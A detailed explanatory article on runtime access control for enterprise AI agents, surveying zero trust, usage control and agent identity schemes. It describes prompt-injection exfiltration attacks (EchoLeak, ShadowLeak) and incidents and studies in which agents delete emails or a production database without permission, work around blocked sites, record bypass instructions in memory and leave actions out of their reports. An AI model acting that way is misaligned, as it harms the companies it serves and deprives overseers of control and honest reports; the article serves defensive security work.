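# Continuous contextual security for enterprise AI agents

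## Fixed permissions and continuous checks

Continuous contextual security protects company systems from misuse by the AI agents working inside them. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and calling tools, such as a mailbox search or a bank transfer. Security teams have traditionally set a program's permissions before it starts. With continuous contextual security, software reassesses the agent's circumstances, permissions and actions while the agent works, and can block an action or withdraw access at any point. "Context" means the facts these decisions may use: who made the request, the task, the data involved, the agent's earlier steps and the current risk.

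Most components of continuous contextual security come from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource, and some are fifty years old. The pressure to combine them is recent and arises because an agent chooses its own next step, partly based on text that outsiders can write.

### The agent loop

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on enforcing rules over agents, describes an agent as a language model, a set of tools and a control program called the harness. A tool call is one request to one tool, with its arguments, such as sending a specific amount to a specific account. The harness gives the model the user's request and a record of all previous tool calls and their results. The model either replies with the next tool call or declares the task complete. If there is a call, the harness runs it, adds the result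 to the record and returns the updated record to the model.

For example, an invoice agent might read a company mailbox and pay suppliers through a banking tool. An accounts clerk asks it to pay this morning's invoices. The model calls the mail tool to list new messages, opens one, and finds a €4,200 bill from a paper supplier. It looks through past payments, calls the banking tool with the amount and account number, and then opens the next message. Nobody specified this sequence in advance, and the account number came from an email.

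In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) contrast agents with conventional distributed software, where programmers fix in code which component calls which and keep the control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent decides what to do while running, based on text that mixes instructions with outside material. This mixing makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent reads and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. Agents also go wrong without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" result, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

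### Subjects, roles, attributes and least privilege

An access decision concerns the subject requesting access, the resource it wants to use, and the operation it wants to perform, such as reading or paying. The classic model is a table with subjects down the side, resources along the top and permitted operations in the cells. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu pointed out the model's underlying assumptions, that a right exists whether or not the subject is using it and that it allows repeated access until somebody explicitly revokes it.

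Filling in such a table person by person is laborious, so companies group permissions into roles. Everyone with the role "accounts payable" may read the invoice mailbox and make payments. Attributes are more general than roles. They are facts about the subject, the resource or the surroundings, and a rule can combine them freely. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a rule that lets every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. When a new nurse joins, the hospital assigns the right attributes and does not need to change the rule. A rule for the invoice agent might allow payments to registered suppliers, below €5,000, during business hours.

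*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The paper also recommended denying access by default and listing the conditions that permit it, because a mistake in such a list tends to cause a refusal, which someone soon notices.

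Least privilege requires knowing in advance what a job involves. An agent gets a new job with each request, and the permissions it needs depend partly on how it chooses to do the work. Zhou and Zhang describe a report that an agent could prepare either on the company's own machine or through an outside analysis service. If the agent uses the outside service, it may need every permission it requests and still expose far more data than the task requires.

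Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the central difficulty with a tool that sends money. If the user has asked for a refund to the person who sent money last week, calling the tool is proper. If the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, the same call by the same agent with the same credentials is theft. Static access control fixes permissions before the work starts and doesn't reconsider them for each task, so it must either permit the tool, which allows money to be stolen during any inbox summary, or forbid it, which blocks refunds.

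Tiffany and colleagues think that policies written ahead of time suit single-purpose agents. For an agent that pays invoices, a cap on payments and a list of registered suppliers would stop many thefts with little effort. But the clerk will also want the agent to summarize the mailbox, so it won't have a single purpose. Even for paying invoices, the right amount and account depend on the invoice the agent has just opened, which no administrator has seen.

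### Deciding and enforcing

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), another NIST guide, divides the work of applying access rules among three components. A policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. A policy administrator carries out the decision, for instance by generating a credential or ordering a connection closed. A policy enforcement point sits between the subject and the resource and opens, monitors and ends the connection. Some products combine the engine and the administrator.

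For the invoice agent, the enforcement point could be a gateway between the harness and the bank's interface. The gateway would consult a separate service that holds the policies, so the company could change its rules without rebuilding every tool. Even a sound policy can fail if the agent can reach the bank by another route, because the payment then bypasses the gateway.

Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they have passed the checkpoint. They want this trusted area to be as small as possible. An agent that logs in and then makes forty tool calls without further checks stays in the trusted area for its whole session.

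### Three moments for a check

A company can check an agent's permission when it assigns the permission, when it issues an access token (a time-limited credential that a system accepts as proof of permission), or when the agent acts. The company has more facts available at each successive stage.

| Moment | What the company can know | What it cannot know yet |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator assigns rights to the invoice agent | The agent's identity, its department, its general purpose, the tools it may call | Who will ask for what, which emails will arrive, whom the agent will try to pay |
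| The agent starts a session and receives a token | Which clerk started the session, the time, the state of the machine, perhaps the task | What the agent will read, and what it will do after reading it |
| The agent calls a tool | The tool and its arguments, all earlier calls and their results, anything that has changed since the session began | Whether a plausible invoice is honest |

Suppose the agent receives a one-hour token at 9:00. At 9:20 it opens an email containing planted instructions to pay €3,900 to a stranger's account, and a minute later it calls the banking tool. Repeating the 9:00 check would not reveal the problem, because the agent, the clerk and the machine have not changed. A check on the call itself can compare the account number with the supplier register, or verify that the clerk wanted a payment made. If the company then suspends the clerk at 9:30, the token will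 still look valid until 10:00 unless some component checks whether anything has changed.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. They advised scepticism towards any scheme that gains speed by storing the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update all the stored results. A token is one such stored result, and it can also omit details of what the user permitted. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice, and the system turns this into a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service then validates the credential correctly, but the credential doesn't specify Alice as the recipient.

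Checking at the moment of action adds delay to each call, and a check that uses history needs somewhere to store it. These checks also can't catch every problem. For example, a payment against a skilfully forged invoice from a registered supplier may look the same as a payment against a real one.

Attribute-based control is continuous only if the system evaluates each request afresh. Hu and colleagues write in their guide that a decision can change between requests when somebody changes an attribute value, without any rewriting of rules. But if a company evaluates its attribute rule at 9:00 and stores the answer in a token that lasts until 10:00, permissions are static for that hour. The guide does not cover real-time and contextual mechanisms in detail.

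Frequent checks are not enough either. The rule about registered suppliers, €5,000 and business hours would stop the payment of €3,900 to a stranger. But if planted text made the agent pay a registered supplier twice, the rule would not stop the second payment, however often the gateway evaluated it, because it uses no fact that distinguishes that payment from the first. How often a system checks and which facts it consults are separate design choices, and a product can be strong on only one of them.

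### From usage control to "guardian agents"

The idea of checking permissions during use is much older than language-model agents. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed what happens when an owner revokes a user's access to a file that the user has open. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off may severely disrupt the work. Park and Sandhu describe task-based authorisation, which Thomas and Sandhu proposed in 1997. Under this approach, a right is created for a particular activity and expires after one use or a fixed number of uses.

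Park and Sandhu's own model, usage control, brought such ideas into one framework with three kinds of test. Authorisations are based on the attributes of the subject and resource. Obligations are things the subject must do, such as accepting terms. Conditions depend on the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. The system can apply each test before access begins or while it continues, and a failed test during use can end access at once. Park and Sandhu wrote in 2004 that ongoing authorisation was rarely implemented.

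They also introduced the mutable attribute, which changes as a result of access. If the invoice agent has an allowance of €10,000 a day, a payment of €4,200 reduces what remains to €5,800, and a later request for €6,000 fails, although no administrator has changed the rules. *Specifying a Usage Control System*, from the research institute fortiss, deals with how much harder it is to specify a system's intended behaviour when authorisation is continuous and attributes can change.

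Usage control fits agents imperfectly in one respect. It typically governs a long access, such as an hour of paid music, which a system can cut short, whereas an agent's action, such as a bank transfer, may leave little time to interrupt it. Continuous supervision of an agent should therefore cover the whole session. In practice, the system checks each tool call before it runs and can end the session between calls.

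Zero trust began as a response to companies that guarded the edge of the network and gave broad access to whoever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised the case against trust based on network location, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name. Under the definition by Rose and colleagues, a company trusts no user or machine on the basis of its location or ownership, gives each session the least privilege the task needs, and keeps re-evaluating trust during the session. Their "subjects" include applications and other non-human entities, so the definition covers agents. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example zero trust systems from commercial technology.

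The guide is less strict about timing than the name suggests. The evaluation before a session need only have happened "sometime recently", and policy determines what triggers another, such as elapsed time, a request for a new resource or unusual activity. The guide also distinguishes singular evaluation, which judges each request alone, from contextual evaluation, which considers the subject's recent history. Singular evaluation can be faster, but contextual evaluation can raise an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly requests more than 100, or when an accountant logs in to the financial system at midnight from an unfamiliar place. Neither alert would help much if an invoice agent made one fraudulent payment of ordinary size during working hours.

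Fixed permissions do not account for the agent's task. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argued that the safety of an action depends on its purpose. The same command to delete an email may tidy an inbox or destroy evidence. Their prototype, Conseca, uses a language model to write a policy for each request, based on the request and other trusted facts. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

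Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with fixed policies on 20 file and email tasks, averaging over five trials. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks. With a fixed policy that forbade every change to files or mail, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. With a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2, but it also forwarded security emails when a planted message instructed it to. With Conseca, it completed 12.0, and Conseca blocked the forwarding except where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. One planted message is weak evidence about resistance to attack, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves. The failures of the two fixed policies are more persuasive because they follow from what the rules permit and would recur with a better model.

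The checks during use, the changing attributes, the use of history and the separation of deciding from enforcing are all old. The new element is an agent that receives its task in ordinary language and whose next step may depend on a stranger's email. The 1997 proposal also included tasks, but treated them as activities of the enterprise, whereas Tsai and Bagdasarian had to derive limits from whatever a user typed.

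"Continuous, contextual security" is a marketing phrase that Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, used in a product announcement at the RSA Conference on 23 March 2026. Zenity criticised rival products for relying on periodic scans and analysis of single prompts, which it said miss attacks that develop over several interactions. It claimed three capabilities for its own product: a threat engine that follows chains of interaction across users, agents and sessions; updates whenever a configuration, permission or connector changes; and a component that combines these signals to rank risks. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called the product the first platform to unify them in a real-time view, but the announcement contains no measurements.

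Zenity also presented the product as groundwork for "guardian agents", a term from the research firm Gartner. It quoted Gartner describing a shift "from passive monitoring to active, real-time protection". The three new capabilities are mostly for monitoring, since they detect, display and rank. Zenity mentions blocking only in its general description of the company, which lists "inline prevention" among its services. A buyer would need to find out which tool calls the product can stop before they take effect, and whether it has access to the user's request. The second point is not clear from the word "contextual", which Rose and colleagues use for a subject's recent history and Tsai and Bagdasarian use for the purpose of the request.

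## Failures that a one-time permission check misses

A team has to decide which failures it wants to stop before it can say which facts its checks need. Five kinds of failure can get past a check that runs only once, whether that is when an administrator assigns rights or when a session starts. The invoice agent could suffer any of them:

- The agent uses a permitted action for the wrong purpose, for instance by searching the mailbox for salary details because a supplier's email told it to.
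- The agent takes permitted steps that do harm in combination. It reads one supplier's price list, then quotes the prices in a reply to a competitor.
- Something changes after approval, such as the agent's memory, its instructions, a tool's description or its connectors (links to other company systems).
- A thief uses the agent's valid access token.
- The agent makes a damaging mistake with no attacker involved. The bank's interface times out, and the agent pays the same invoice again.

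An incident can involve several of these failures at once. The cases below are from 2025 and 2026, and a tighter fixed permission would have prevented the harm in only some of them.

### A permitted search for an outsider's purpose

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from company material, which can include emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations (United Nations University). In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee planted instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it could follow the instructions, collect sensitive data from elsewhere and place the data in a request that the outsider could observe, all without the employee clicking on anything. Aim Labs' report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click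 AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation" because text from outside the company directs the model to data meant only for people inside it.

Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists severity scores for EchoLeak of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

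Copilot had permission for every document it read. But the employee's question did not call for the data, and the instruction to fetch it came from a stranger's email. Only Microsoft was in a position to notice this mismatch, since it ran the service and held the question, the retrieved text and the answer together. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the exploit evaded Microsoft's filter for planted instructions.

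A narrower fixed permission would have limited the damage but not prevented it. A company could have blocked Copilot from reading its payroll files, but Copilot has to read company data to be useful, and whatever it could still read would have remained exposed. Blocking it from reading any external email would have closed this route, but Copilot could then not have answered questions about customers' emails. The invoice agent could not work under such a rule because its invoices come from outside the company.

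Aim Labs says that any application built on a language model might be vulnerable to similar attacks if it accepts untrusted input, which follows from how the attack works. It also says that existing public guardrails do not help, but this is a vendor's claim, since Aim Labs offers a guardrail of its own.

### Reading mail and browsing the web

Copilot's search would have done little harm if the data could not have reached the attacker. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a channel for sending data out. Many useful agents have the same three features.

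Researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, using an agent that had the user's permission to read their Gmail and browse the web. An email with visually hidden text instructed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and then visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. Checking either permission alone would have revealed no problem, because the user had granted both.

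In this case the warning sign was the outgoing address, which contained material from the inbox and led to a site unrelated to the user's task. However, the agent sent the request from the service's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the user's browser and the monitoring software on company machines might therefore have no record of it. A company that relies on such monitoring would need the service's operator to run the check, or at least supply the logs.

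A fixed rule forbidding web browsing in any session with a mailbox attached could have stopped ShadowLeak, but it would also have removed much of the reason for connecting a research agent to mail. A list of approved destinations is less restrictive, but EchoLeak shows how it can fail. Microsoft already limited the domains that Copilot's output could contact, but the list controlled only the first destination, and the exploit sent its data through an approved Microsoft service that passed it on. A stateful policy, in which permissions depend on earlier actions, could allow browsing until the agent opens private mail and block it afterward.

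### Changes after approval

People approve an agent with certain instructions, tools and memories. Any of these can change while its permissions stay the same.

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted part of the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. The same workflow had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked the agent to suggest what to delete or archive in her real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting at once. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* quotes her post saying that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, puts the loss at over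 200 emails.

Yue attributed the failure to context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so during a long session the software compresses the earlier part. The real inbox was much larger than the test inbox, and the compression apparently dropped her instruction to ask first. This cause is likely but not established. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and might have missed one.

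The software running OpenClaw could have detected that it had just compacted the session and that a deletion was about to go ahead with no confirmation on record. But a fixed permission would have been enough for the task Yue had set, because an agent that only makes suggestions needs to read mail but not delete it. If she later approved some of the suggestions and wanted the agent to carry them out, it would need permission to delete. The confirmation requirement would then have to be enforced by the mail tool or a gateway, where compaction can't remove it.

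An agent can also change the information its later sessions start with. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that run into ordinary errors, describes a coding agent that looked for a data file on a website blocked by the test environment. The agent worked out that the site was blocked and wrote a note about it in the project's persistent memory, which later sessions can read. Because of a setting that made it persist with its goal, the agent then continued, found a way around the block, and added instructions for the bypass to the note. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the memory entry. The study did not test whether a later session would use the note, but a permission check done before the note was written could not have taken it into account.

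A tool can also change after a company approves it. Sapien, the policy system built by Tiffany and colleagues, generates its rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation, on the assumption that the tools behave as documented. If the maker of a supplier-lookup tool changes what it does, both that assumption and the company's approval go out of date. A fixed rule can catch some of these changes by blocking any tool whose description differs from the approved version, but it would miss a tool that behaves differently under the same description.

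### A valid token in a thief's hands

Drift is a chatbot from the company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held an access token for each connection. According to Salesloft's account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then moved on to Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the campaign, that the attackers used the tokens against Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. They exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The chatbot did not malfunction,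 and the attackers could have done the same with a token from any other connected program.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline precise enough to show when someone might have intervened. At 22:14 UTC on 12 August, the attacker used the stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account and listed every type of record there. Over the next two days, the attacker studied the structure of the support cases, counted accounts and users, and looked up the system's request limit. On 17 August, the attacker used a new network address to export the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Customers had pasted credentials into some cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them.

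The integration had permission to read support cases, and Salesforce received a valid token. In the four and a half days between the first login and the export, the attacker used the chatbot's credential to survey the whole database from an unfamiliar address. Salesforce's logs recorded such activity, and both Salesforce and Cloudflare could in principle have acted on it. Cloudflare learned of the theft only on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. It now recommends alerts for large exports and unfamiliar logins, but concedes that logs of traffic between two outside services are hard to capture. An alert triggered by the first listing of records would have left days to respond, compared with about three minutes for one triggered by the export.

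Query volume is also an inconsistent sign of theft. Thieves using tokens stolen from another supplier, Klue, sent nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes to one victim but took data from a second over more than six hours, according to VPN Central's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce CRM data through stolen OAuth tokens*.

A simple fixed rule stopped this attack at one company. Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says the attempts failed because Okta had restricted the network addresses from which Salesforce would accept connections. An administrator had set the rule in advance, but Salesforce had to apply it each time somebody presented the token. A check made only when the token was issued would not have stopped the attackers. Okta also recommends binding each token cryptographically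 to the client that requested it, so that a copy does not work on another machine.

Okta has products to sell, but its account of the blocked attempts rests on its own logs. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta also escaped a similar theft through the supplier Gainsight that began in October 2025. Many online services do not offer address restrictions, and Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that setting them up was manual work requiring input from every vendor in the chain. The restrictions would also fail if the thief sent requests from the supplier's own servers, which is a realistic worry because attackers have already been inside Drift's cloud environment.

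Checks inside the agent's harness would not have helped. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien assumes an uncompromised user session and a harness that every tool call passes through. A thief with a copied token can contact Salesforce directly, so the system that accepts the token has to do the checking.

### A deletion that nobody asked for

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential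 that would allow the deletion and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway, the hosting provider, accepted it for the deletion. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold live data.

The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive actions unless someone requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The deletion is much better evidence that prompt instructions do not work as an enforcement point.

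Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could restrict tokens to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but that PocketOS had one with access to the whole account. He concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. But he describes no token limited to particular operations, except in a scheme for third-party apps. Restricting the token to the production environment would still have allowed the deletion, while restricting it to domain changes would have prevented it.

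Cursor and Railway each had some of the facts that could have exposed the mistake. Cursor's software had access to the facts that the task concerned staging, that the agent had taken a credential from an unrelated file, and that it was about to send a deletion command. Railway received an authenticated request like those it gets from automated deployment scripts, with no information about the task. It could have known that the volume held production data. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API the agent used deleted immediately.

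When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab later reported that Railway had recovered all the data and had extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes an earlier loss in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system.

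### How agents respond to obstacles

Incidents that reach the news are weak evidence of how readily agents behave like this. Jha and colleagues tested it by putting obstacles in the agents' way. They define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to an ordinary error, with no attacker present.

The researchers ran agents on seven tasks in isolated software environments that could simulate errors. Each task had its own error, and the researchers also ran it without the error. Four tasks concerned local files: a missing file, a missing piece of software, a file the agent had no permission to read, and a file that required administrator rights. Three concerned the web: a page that did not exist, a page that loaded only in part, and a site that returned a "too many requests" error. The study covered five agent systems and models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

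A language model then compared each run with a list of 13 behaviours that the researchers had drawn up from earlier runs. The list includes reading unrelated files, getting around a site's access limits, using administrator rights, contacting strangers and falsely reporting success. Human experts agreed with the model's choice of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they checked and with its severity rating in 89.2%.

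Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user, including 41% of those they had carried out successfully. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. This contrast matters more than the 64.9% figure because it links the behaviours to the errors.

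Jha and colleagues also found that the meltdown rate depended heavily on the type of obstacle. The share of runs with a meltdown was 91.7% when a site refused further requests and 89.4% for the protected file, but 14.4% for the partly loaded page and 10.6% for the missing software. A company therefore can't apply the overall figure to its own agents without knowing which errors they encounter. The overall figure also counts plans and failed attempts, as well as advice to the user to loosen a security setting. In the protected-file task, the user had asked for a value from that file, so some users might have welcomed the use of administrator rights. Three of the agent systems had full access to files and the command line. An invoice agent with four tools and no command line would have fewer ways to go wrong, but it could still respond to a rejected account number by searching the web for another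 one and sending the payment there.

More capable models did not solve the problem. Five of the 13 behaviours became more frequent with each step up in capability among the OpenAI models, and more reasoning effort did not reduce meltdowns. The trend is tentative because the researchers ran fewer tests on models other than GPT-5. In a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs contained a medium- or high-severity behaviour, although the model reported its actions more openly.

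Runs with meltdowns tended to be longer, so the researchers calculated the effect of stopping every run after a set number of steps. A limit of three steps would have prevented 69.8% of the meltdowns but cut off 49.8% of the successful, error-free runs. A limit of ten would have prevented only 20.0% and still cut off 10.6%. The error message looks like a more useful signal than the length of the run. A system could apply stricter rules after a failed call and check whether the agent's next step goes beyond the user's request, though the study did not test this. Jha and colleagues caution that existing defences assume an attacker, so their success against attacks does not show that they prevent meltdowns.

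### Choosing what to defend against

Fixed permissions should come first. Mail access without permission to delete would have protected Yue's inbox, an address restriction did protect Okta, and a token limited to domain changes would have saved PocketOS's database. None of these limits requires software that interprets a task. For the invoice agent, the equivalent steps are to remove its permission to delete mail, have the bank accept its token only from the company's gateway, and keep all other credentials off the machine where it runs.

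Continuous checks guard against the harm an agent can do with permissions it needs. The invoice agent has to read strangers' emails and send money, so no fixed rule can take away either ability.

Public reports are a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is. Researchers found EchoLeak and ShadowLeak by looking for such flaws, and the losses at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox became known because the owners posted about them. A team would do better to rank failures by what irreversible actions its own agent could take. For an agent that pays invoices, a wrong payment would rank well above a badly sorted mailbox.

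| Failure | Facts needed to detect it | Who is likely to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action used for the wrong purpose | The user's request, the action and its arguments, and who wrote the text that prompted it | The operator of the agent's harness |
| Permitted steps that do harm in combination | Earlier calls and their results, whether the agent has read private data, and where outgoing data will end up | The operator of the harness; the customer's own monitoring may see nothing |
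| Change after approval | Instructions, memory, connectors and tool descriptions at approval and now, and a record of any required confirmation | The operator of the harness, together with whoever keeps the approval record |
| Valid token in the wrong hands | The network address and client software presenting the token, the integration's usual queries and volumes, and theft reports from suppliers | The system that accepts the token |
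| Damaging mistake with no attacker | The task and its environment, recent errors, the origin of any credential, and whether anyone can undo the action | The operator of the harness for the task; the target system for the effect |

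## Giving each agent an identity and an upper limit on access

Any check that runs during an agent's work will sometimes miss an attack or a mistake, and some actions will reach a system by a route that has no check. In either case, the agent can do whatever its credentials allow, so a fixed upper limit on access determines how much damage it can cause.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before it needs another independent decision. If the invoice agent can pay any amount to any account without a second approval, its maximum completed effect is to empty the bank account.

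The guide also describes an action that a fixed limit would not catch. An invoice agent detects that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task. To stop the renewal, the system would have to check it against the task or require separate approval. OpenAI sells agents, and the guide reports no tests of its advice, although much of it extends established security practice.

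### Inventory, owners and credentials

A company has to know which agents it runs before it can limit them. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of pilot and production agents that records each one's accountable owner, business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The invoice agent's entry might name the head of accounts payable as its owner and list the mailbox, the supplier register and the banking tool.

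In Entra, its identity service, Microsoft divides this responsibility between two roles. A sponsor answers for the agent on the business side and decides when the company no longer needs it. An owner handles technical operations and incidents. Disabling an agent in Entra stops it from getting new tokens but leaves its permissions in the directory, so the agent can use them all again without fresh approval if somebody re-enables it. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a policy now in preview can disable an agent after 90 days of inactivity and delete it after 455. The disabled agent would keep its permissions for the year in between unless an administrator removed them.

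Each agent needs its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on public comments, describes people sharing their passwords with agents or running agents under their own accounts. The company then can't reliably tell from its records whether the person or the agent acted.

Shared API keys cause a similar problem. An API key is a fixed secret that a program sends with its requests, and anyone who obtains it can use it. NIST points out that these keys usually give broad access to a service and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. The PocketOS agent found its token in such a place. NIST recommends short-lived tokens that are valid for one resource and, where possible, only for the client that requested them. Once an agent has its own credentials, the company must still cancel the old key, or it will keep working. OpenAI also recommends keeping credentials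 out of the text the model reads.

The administrator can then grant the fewest permissions that cover the agent's tasks. OpenAI suggests starting with a clearly defined purpose and expanding access only once there is evidence that the limits work. It also warns that an update can add a write action to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner reviews it.

### Three ways for an agent to get access

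An agent can act for a signed-in user (delegated access), act as itself, or have its own user account. The choice determines whose permissions limit the agent and whose name appears in the log. In Entra, it also determines which policies apply.

| Arrangement | Whose permissions apply | Name in the log | Policies that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for a signed-in user | The overlap of the user's and the agent's | The user's, with the agent's ID beside it | Those aimed at users |
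| Acts as itself | The agent's alone | The agent's | Those aimed at agent identities |
| Has its own user account | The account's, within the permissions granted to the agent | The account's, with a link to the agent | Those aimed at agents' user accounts |

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber tested delegated access in May 2026. His agent sent an outsider an email with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail log listed Graeber as the user and recorded the agent's ID in a separate field, so anyone who searched by user alone could have blamed him. The log also showed the network address of a Microsoft server, so he had to match the entry with a second log to find the address the request came from.

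The sign-in record for the same test listed multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) as satisfied because the token already recorded that Graeber had passed it. This is evidence that he had signed in, but not that he wanted the email sent.

When an agent acts as itself, no user's permissions restrict it. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* reports a test with an assistant that answered employees' questions about pay. Okta first set it up as a service app, the kind of identity that ordinary programs use to call each other. The assistant received permission to read every salary in the company and change anyone's pay, although the employee using it could do neither. When Okta gave it an agent identity, the same request failed. This is a vendor's demonstration with permissions Okta chose, but it illustrates how an agent can give users access they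 don't otherwise have. A separate identity would not prevent this by itself, because an agent with permission to read all salaries can still read them when it acts as itself. The access decision also has to take the user's own limits into account.

An agent that runs overnight with nobody signed in is suited to acting as itself. A user account suits an agent that works like a team member, with its own mailbox and access to chat. Delegated access is usually better for payments that a clerk requests, because the clerk's limits apply automatically. One agent may need more than one of these arrangements. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that normally acts on a user's behalf but calls a text-message service as itself, because users have no access to that service.

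### A token request under Conditional Access

Conditional Access is the part of Entra that decides whether to issue an access token. Suppose the invoice agent runs at 2:00 a.m. under its own identity and needs to read the invoice mailbox.

1. The agent requests a token. Its credentials belong to its "blueprint", a template from which a company can create several agents.
2. Entra identifies the subject and the resource. Each token has exactly one of each, here the agent and the mail service. The agent will need a separate token for the banking tool.
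3. Entra finds the policies that cover this subject and resource. The company might have one that blocks every agent identity except those it has approved.
4. Entra checks the risk condition, if a policy has one. A separate Microsoft service rates the likelihood that somebody has compromised the agent as low, medium or high, based on its behaviour. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* lists this rating, marked as a preview feature, as the only condition available for agent identities.
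5. Entra refuses the token if a policy blocks the request, and otherwise issues it. It can't ask for further proof, as it would with a person, because no one is present to respond.
6. The agent presents the token to the mail service, which checks it and decides what the agent may do there.

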